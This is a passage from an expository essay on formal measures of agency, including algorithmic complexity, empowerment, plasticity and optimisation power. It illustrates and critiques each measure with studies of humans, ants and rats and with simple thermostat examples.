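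The method can't handle longer strings, because the number of machines needed grows too fast. The *block decomposition method* therefore cuts a long string into short blocks and adds up the estimates for the distinct blocks, plus log n for each block that occurs n times. It misses any pattern that extends over many blocks. Zenil and colleagues say that their approach, unlike compression, can find programs that produce parts of π. This seems optimistic for long stretches of π, because the method estimates each block separately, and a program for π is much longer than a block of a dozen bits, so it doesn't help to describe one.

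### People who try to be random

Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*, used the coding theorem method to study how well people imitate chance. Over ten months, 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 took part online. In four tasks, they tried to make their responses look random as they made up 12 coin tosses and 10 die rolls, pointed 10 times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid. In a fifth task, they tried to guess the next card 10 times.

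In all five tasks, the estimated complexity of the responses rose until about age 25, declined slowly until 60 and then fell faster. But age explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between people. The study also compared different people at each age, so it can't separate the effect of ageing from differences between generations.

*A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* reports that the short-string measure gave human sequences higher values than truly random ones, so a high score doesn't quite mean success at being random. The likely reason is that the measure favours short strings in which every symbol occurs about equally often. People tend to balance the symbols this way, while real dice often repeat a number. Some of the difference between ages might therefore come from how carefully people avoid repetition.

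The participants were certainly agents, but their scores are not evidence of this. They had been told to produce complex strings, and tossing a real coin would have produced such strings without instructions.

### Ants that pass on a route

*The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence* (Ryabko and Reznikova, 2009) describes experiments in which ants had to pass on a string the experimenters had chosen. Each colony had access to a maze that forked left or right up to six times, with syrup at the end of only one path. The experimenters put a scout at the syrup and let it return to the nest, where it touched antennae with a few foragers. They then removed the scout and replaced the maze with a clean copy, so that the foragers could follow neither the scout nor its scent. The foragers found the right path far more often than expected by chance.

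The experimenters timed the contact between the scout and the foragers. Here are their average times for all the routes with six turns (L for left, R for right), together with the complexity that Zenil and colleagues later estimated by the coding theorem method:

| Route | Seconds | Trials | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 88 | 5 | 5 |
| LLLLLL | 90 | 8 | 5 |
| LRLRLR | 130 | 4 | 8 |
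| RLRLRL | 135 | 8 | 8 |
| RLRRRL | 180 | 6 | 8 |
| LRLLRL | 200 | 5 | 8 |
| RRLRRR | 220 | 7 | 7 |

The constant routes took the least time, the alternating ones more, and the irregular ones the most. If regularity made no difference, the seven routes would fall into this order only once in 210 times. Ryabko and Reznikova conclude that ants can use simple regularities to compress a message.

The effect is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Ryabko and Reznikova sorted the routes by how regular they look to people. Only one or two scouts managed the mazes with six forks, so the trials may mostly reflect the habits of a few ants. A scout might also take less time to communicate a regular route because it remembers the route better, even if the message is no shorter.

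Across all fifteen routes in the experiment, Zenil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a route's estimated complexity and the time ants took to pass it on. The correlation for entropy was 0.62. However, the routes had between two and six turns, and longer routes are both more complex and slower to pass on. The number of turns alone has a correlation of 0.63 with the published times. For the seven routes in the table, where length is not a factor, the correlation with estimated complexity is 0.65, which is not reliably distinguishable from zero with only seven points. The ants also passed on the alternating routes much faster than two of the irregular ones, although the estimated complexity is just as high.

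In another experiment, scout ants had to tell other ants which of 30 branches had syrup. At first, every branch was equally likely to have it, and scouts took 70 to 82 seconds to report branch 11. The experimenters then put the syrup on branch 10 a third of the time and on branch 20 another third. When they later made all branches equally likely again, scouts took only 5 to 15 seconds to report branch 11. Ryabko and Reznikova suggest that the ants had short signals for 10 and 20 and added or subtracted the difference. Practice might explain part of the speedup, but times were shortest near branches 10 and 20. The ants seem to have given frequent messages shorter codes, as Catt and colleagues' decoder does with frequent chess moves.

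These results are about communication. The experimenters chose the routes, so the complexity of the foragers' turns comes from the maze, as in Simon's example. Using regularities to shorten a message doesn't require an agent, since a file compressor does that too.

### Complexity that falls with success

Zenil and colleagues also analysed records of rats that played against a computer. Each rat chose one of two holes and got food if the computer had failed to predict its choice. Against the weakest of three prediction programs, the rats soon found simple patterns that the program couldn't predict, and their choices became less complex as they won more food. Against the strongest program, they found no such pattern, and their choices continued to look random.

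Ranking the rats by the complexity of their choices would put the baffled ones above the successful ones. That complexity depended on the opponent, and complex choices were useful only against an opponent that could exploit anything simpler.

Another approach is to change a system's inputs and measure how the compressibility of its outputs changes. Zenil developed such tests for cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, recount that Zenil first used compression to sort automata by behaviour, and later examined how this behaviour changes with the starting state.

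One could test a thermostat by giving it 1,000 cold readings, then 1,000 patternless ones, and compressing each set of outputs. A working thermostat's outputs are very compressible for the cold readings and incompressible for the patternless ones. A stuck thermostat's outputs are compressible in both cases, and a coin tosser's are incompressible in both. The test therefore identifies which of the three systems responds to its readings, which no measure of a single output string can do.

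But a plain wire that copies its input also passes the test. The test can also miss a system that responds to every input. Suppose a thermostat contains a patternless list of 1,000 bits, and at each step the next bit determines whether it follows the reading or does the reverse. Every reading affects an output, but the outputs are incompressible in both trials.

LuValle and colleagues avoid the second problem by changing a single input and checking whether the output changes. They also show that responding to inputs isn't enough for agency. They construct pairs of controllers that respond to their inputs to exactly the same degree, though only one in each pair succeeds at its task. An example is a working thermostat and a reversed one, which heats the room when it is warm. The two have the same values on all the measures above, up to a constant. LuValle and colleagues conclude that the complexity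 of a system's responses doesn't by itself measure agency.

### Unpredictability as the mark of an agent

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) nevertheless makes a kind of unpredictability essential to agency. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that its present inputs don't fully determine, its own rule for generating actions, and a two-way exchange with its environment. The central theorem is that, for any autonomous system that can pursue arbitrary goals, some question about its future behaviour is *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case.

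The proof builds a universal Turing machine out of the system, using the environment as the tape. Deciding whether the system will ever reach a certain state is then equivalent to deciding whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs.

The result holds only because the goals are "arbitrary" and so include imitating any program. A thermostat that waits for two cold readings before it heats has an internal state, a rule and an exchange with the room, but it has so few states that anyone can work out everything it could do. The same is true in principle of any deterministic system with finite memory in a finite, deterministic world. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have limited resources and leaves the effect of these limits to later work.

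Undecidability also differs from ordinary unpredictability. A thermostat could work normally but also check one odd number per step, and switch off permanently if that number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the thermostat will ever switch off permanently. Its output on any given day is still easy to predict, and the search hardly makes it more of an agent.

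Azadi also claims that the complexity of an unpredictable deterministic system's history grows in proportion to time. This is wrong if the system is computable. A program that contains the rule, the starting state and the number of steps can print the whole history, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The program's running time may grow instead. The physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures this as the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. Logical depth is low for a constant string, which is quick to compute, and for a record of coin tosses, which the program just copies out.

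Unpredictability alone doesn't make something an agent. If it did, a fair coin would be a better example than any person, because no one can predict its next toss better than chance. Azadi could answer that a coin isn't autonomous by the definition, because it has no internal rule and pursues nothing. But then the rule and the goals distinguish the agent from the coin, and unpredictability is at most a consequence of them, and not a reliable one. Dennett's intentional stance works because knowing what a system wants often makes it easier to predict. For example, a beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the next move but can predict who will win, while someone watching a coin can't make any comparable prediction.

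## Measuring how much actions change

If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its heater, the thermostat still gives the same output after every history. Its outputs are as complex as before, but they no longer affect the room. To measure their effect, we have to compare what actually happened with what would or could have happened otherwise. The proposed measures differ mainly in how they make this comparison.

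### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a way to score how good a situation is for any creature, whatever its needs. They observed that money gives a person more options, and that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

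They therefore treat acting as sending a message. The actions are the signal, the surroundings are the channel, and the agent's own later sensor reading is what arrives. The n-step *empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; S)

Here S is the sensor reading after the n actions and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions over sequences of n actions.

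If each action has only one possible result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Suppose a walker in a corridor of five squares senses which square it is on and can step left, step right or stay. Stepping into a wall has the same effect as staying.

| Steps | Starting in the middle | Starting at one end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 2 squares, 1 bit |
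| 2 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 4 squares, 2 bits |
| 4 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 5 squares, 2.32 bits |

The walker has nine possible sequences of two actions, but from the middle they lead to only five squares. For example, "left, right" ends on the same square as "stay, stay", so the two sequences count as one.

Uncertain results lower the capacity. In the draughty room, heating leads to *warm* with probability 0.9, and turning the heater off leads to it with probability 0.2. A thermostat's one-step empowerment there is about 0.40 bits, compared with 1 bit in the deterministic room.

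Mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it can't show which way the influence runs. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity can, because it assumes the agent can set its actions freely. Any remaining connection must then run from the actions to the reading.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. In the middle of the corridor, a walker's empowerment is the same whether the walker stands still all day or paces up and down. Empowerment also counts only the effects that the agent can sense. A thermostat's heating raises the gas bill, but this adds nothing to the thermostat's empowerment unless the bill is among its inputs.

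### Plasticity and the trade-off

To measure *plasticity*, the influence of observations on actions, Abel and colleagues build on *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for signals that flow both ways. Over n steps it is

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the steps i. Each term is the information that the observations up to step i give about the action at that step, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. An agent's plasticity in a given environment is this sum. For a set of environments, it is the highest value that any of them gives.

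A working thermostat has a plasticity of 1 bit per step if a coin toss determines each reading. A thermostat that is stuck, or that alternates between on and off regardless of the reading, has zero plasticity in every environment.

Massey's formula always starts at the first step. Abel and colleagues extend it to any window of observations and any window of actions, and remove the effect of whatever came before the observation window. Suppose a thermostat's first reading indicates the season, and it then follows a fixed winter or summer programme. Its later readings and outputs are correlated because both depend on the season. But if the observation window starts at the second step, the first reading already accounts for this correlation, so the plasticity is zero.

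Directed information obeys a conservation law. For one agent in one environment, the information that the actions and observations share splits exactly into a part that flows from actions to observations and a part that flows back. The total can't exceed the number of bits that either sequence can hold. With k observations and l actions, it follows that

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min( k log |O| , l log |A| )

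where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. The formula in the paper counts one step too few in each window, which would make the limit zero for a window of a single step.

For ten readings and ten outputs of a thermostat, the limit is 10 bits. A working thermostat whose readings come from coin tosses has 10 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. A thermostat whose outputs come from coin tosses, in a room that always responds to the heater, has no plasticity and 9 bits of empowerment, because its tenth output takes effect only after the last reading.

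The theorem assumes that both sets of signals are finite and that both quantities refer to the same agent, environment and pair of windows. Abel and colleagues show that an agent can reach the limit if there are at least as many possible observations as actions and the observation window is at least as long as the action window. They expect weaker conditions to be enough. They also note that an agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

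A mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the tension between learning and control. In the leftmost room, chance alone decides whether the light is on, and the lever has more influence over the light in each room further right. The mouse can learn most about the random process on the left and has most control on the right. But learning counts as plasticity only if it changes what the mouse does, so a mouse that ignored the lights would have no plasticity in any room.

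The theorem limits what one agent does in one environment, not what it is capable of. The working thermostat's plasticity over all environments is 10 bits, and the empowerment available in the responsive room over all policies is 9 bits. Their sum can exceed the limit of 10 bits because no single run achieves both. A designer can therefore build a system that is very responsive in some circumstances and very influential in others.

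### Optimisation power

Neither empowerment nor plasticity involves a goal, so a walker who wanders about at random can have plenty of empowerment. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks instead how good the outcome is by the agent's own preferences. He needs a ranking of the outcomes and a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is, which may just be counting. The *optimisation power* behind an outcome x is then

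OP(x) = −log₂ ( share of outcomes at least as good as x )

Suppose a householder wants as many warm hours as possible out of ten. Each hour is either warm or cold, so there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and only one has ten warm hours. If the thermostat achieves that outcome, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024, and the optimisation power is 10 bits. If it achieves nine warm hours, the share is 11/1,024, and the optimisation power falls to about 6.5 bits.

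These figures give every outcome the same weight. Other weightings give different figures for the same thermostat and the same result. If each hour has a 0.9 probability of being warm without heating, as in summer, ten warm hours have probability 0.35 and count for 1.5 bits. In a winter where each hour's probability is 0.1, they count for 33 bits. If we record only the number of warm hours and weight the eleven possible numbers equally, ten warm hours count for 3.5 bits.

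The result also depends on which preference ranking is used. Thirty coin tosses always produce some string, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy, as with contrived utility functions, is to attribute a preference only if doing so shortens the whole description.

He regards a high figure as strong evidence that something was optimising. One reader of the post objected that this depends on what an optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser in the area would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser is present, even though chance would produce an outcome this good only once in 1,024 tries.

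Optimisation power also does not depend on how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, measuring utility from the worst outcome. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, the second best gets 0.58 bits by rank alone. The new formula gives it zero bits because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total. It would still give zero if the second-best outcome had a utility of 1 instead of 9.

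The new score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. If we add an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the second-best outcome scores 0.58 bits again. Such an addition can lower the score almost to the one from the plain ranking but no further, although the post says it can make the score arbitrarily low. The post concludes that the search for a measure that uses utilities is still open.

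### What counts as doing nothing

One way to choose the weights is to ask what would have happened without the agent. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises the measure as the improbability of reaching the goals if the optimising process were absent. This requires choosing a *null action*.

Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and a lifeguard stands still. Standing still looks like the obvious null action, and by that standard the lifeguard has changed nothing. But if the lifeguard hadn't been there at all, a friend might have swum out instead of waiting for the professional. With made-up probabilities of survival, the comparison could come out like this:

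| Baseline | Chance of survival | Effect of standing still | Optimisation power if the swimmer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lifeguard stands still | 0.10 | 0 | 3.3 bits |
| The lifeguard is absent | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.7 bits |
| The lifeguard does the usual job | 0.95 | −0.85 | 0.07 bits |

None of the three baselines is neutral. Under the first, failing to help counts as harmless. The second depends on what other people would do, and the third already includes the lifeguard's job.

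This difficulty affects any version of optimisation power that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been absent or done nothing. It also affects Ruffini's comparison of a world with its regulator on and off, where a signal of 0 counts as off. Empowerment avoids the problem because it depends on all the available actions and needs no null action, but for the same reason it doesn't score what the lifeguard actually did.

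*Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice of default explicit by assuming a distribution over outcomes, either for not acting or for some default action. A reader replied that finding the right default is the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default that reflects this already contains most of the information the measure was supposed to provide.

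We could also average over the available actions instead of choosing one. If the actions are rescuing and standing still, the baseline is 0.525. If rescuing by front crawl and rescuing by breaststroke count as separate actions, the baseline rises to 0.67, so the result depends on how we encode the actions.

The baseline can also depend on the observer. Yudkowsky remarks that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. They implicitly compare it with what a person would do without effort, rather than with chance.

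### Dividing the credit

Optimisation power scores an outcome, and outcomes usually have several causes. Suppose a room has two thermostats, each with its own heater, and either heater can keep it warm for ten hours. With neither thermostat, the chance of ten warm hours is 1 in 1,024. If we remove one thermostat, the room stays warm, so each seems to contribute nothing, although together they contribute 10 bits. Suppose instead that the room needs both heaters. Removing either thermostat then brings the chance back to 1 in 1,024, so each seems to contribute 10 bits, which adds up to 20 bits instead of 10.

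For such cases, game theory uses the *Shapley value*, which introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds. Each thermostat gets 5 bits in both examples. But the result depends on which causes someone chooses to list. If the second room's electricity supply is also on the list, each of the three causes gets only 3.3 bits.

Luck can contribute to a good outcome. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in a million scores about 20 bits by buying a ticket. Yudkowsky suggests that we can score the plan instead, by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high, if we know the plans' probable consequences and have a utility function. Buying a ticket then gets the same score whether or not the ticket wins. This version needs a measure over plans, which is no easier to choose than one over outcomes.

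A related problem affects empowerment. In a hallway with a light switch at each end, flipping either switch changes the light. If someone at the far end flips theirs at random, the position of your switch gives no information about whether the light is on, so your empowerment is zero. The same is true for the other person, even though the two switches together determine the light. If you can see the other switch before you act, your empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues suggest including such information as *context*, a compact description of the state of the agent's surroundings. Each person then has the full bit, so the measure detects their influence but doesn't divide it between them.

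A common cause of observations and actions, such as the season in the earlier example, can confound a measurement of plasticity. Conditioning on earlier signals removes this confounding only if the cause can be inferred from those signals.

### Longer time spans

All three measures change with the length of time they cover. The middle of the corridor has an advantage of 0.58 bits over the end after one step and none after four. If an agent prefers situations with high empowerment, its preferences therefore depend on how far ahead it looks.

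The amount of information also depends on whether we use the sensor's reading only after the last action or after every action, and Klyubin and colleagues allow both. Over two steps from the middle of the corridor, the final square can carry 2.32 bits about the actions, while the whole path can carry 3.17 bits because each of the nine action sequences produces a different path.

Plasticity depends on the window too, as the thermostat with the seasonal programmes showed. Abel and colleagues let the user choose the window and don't say which one is right.

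A thermostat that keeps a room warm for twenty hours instead of ten gets 20 bits of optimisation power instead of 10, although it is no better at its job. Commenting on MinibearRex's post, Richard Kennaway proposed measuring bits per second, but noted that the rate would rise with the system's clock speed, and a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster. Dividing by the number of decisions would avoid this and give the thermostat 1 bit per hour however long it ran, but the score would then depend on what counts as one decision.

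### When nothing else could have happened

In a closed deterministic world, the starting state determines everything that follows, including what the agent does. Only one course of events happens, so any alternative we compare it with must be imagined.

Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. In the deterministic room, the next reading can be predicted from the thermostat's past outputs, so it gives no further information about what the thermostat will do. In the draughty room, the same thermostat has a plasticity of about 0.6 bits per step.

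Because the definitions are symmetric, a fixed deterministic policy has zero empowerment, even in the draughty room. The heater affects the temperature there, but the outputs add no information because they can be worked out from the readings. One suggestion is that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. If we hold the policy fixed, an ordinary thermostat fails this test, as does every other deterministic system. It passes only if we consider other policies that could have been in its place.

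The original definition of empowerment still works, because Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can choose any sequence of actions. For plasticity, Abel and colleagues suggest letting an outside experimenter change the environment. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the heater, the thermostat's readings reveal the result and its outputs respond, which gives it 1 bit of plasticity. Considering several deterministic environments one by one isn't enough, because the plasticity is zero in each, so the maximum is also zero.

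They also suggest measuring how much observations influence an agent's limited memory, rather than its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five observations can find a deterministic environment unpredictable.

Optimisation power has the same problem, because the actual outcome of a deterministic world has probability 1. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another replied that optimisation power measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed no optimiser was present. This gives a usable number, but it depends partly on that person's beliefs.

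Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, build the observer into the definition. They note that most notions of agency require the agent to make something happen, which seems incompatible with a law that determines everything. So they ask only when a sequence of events looks like the work of an agent to someone who watches it without interfering. At each step, this observer has an observation s and a memory m. There is an *apparent action* if the same pair (s, m) occurs at two different times but something different follows. The observer then suspects a hidden mechanism and interprets it as an action. The amount of apparent action is

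H(S′ | S, M)

which is the observer's average uncertainty about the next observation S′, given the present observation and memory.

Suppose an observer sees only a thermostat's switch, which repeats *heat*, *heat*, *off*, *off* because the room takes two steps to warm up and two to cool down. An observer without memory finds that *heat* is followed equally often by *heat* and *off*, so the measure is 1 bit. An observer who also remembers the previous position can always predict the next one, so the measure falls to zero.

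Noise is unpredictable too, so Biehl and Polani add *apparent goal-directedness*, the number of bits that an ordinary compression program saves on the whole sequence. A particle knocked about at random by molecules shows apparent actions but almost no goal-directedness. The path of a thrown ball is very compressible but shows no apparent actions, provided the observer remembers the ball's previous position and so can work out its speed. A thief trying combinations on a safe shows both. Each attempt starts from the same position but continues differently, and the thief never repeats a combination.

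These two conditions are too weak to pick out agents. A lamp with a loose contact might be on at random for 90 per cent of the steps. The observer's uncertainty is 0.47 bits per step, and a good compression program could shorten a long record by about half, so the lamp shows both apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness.
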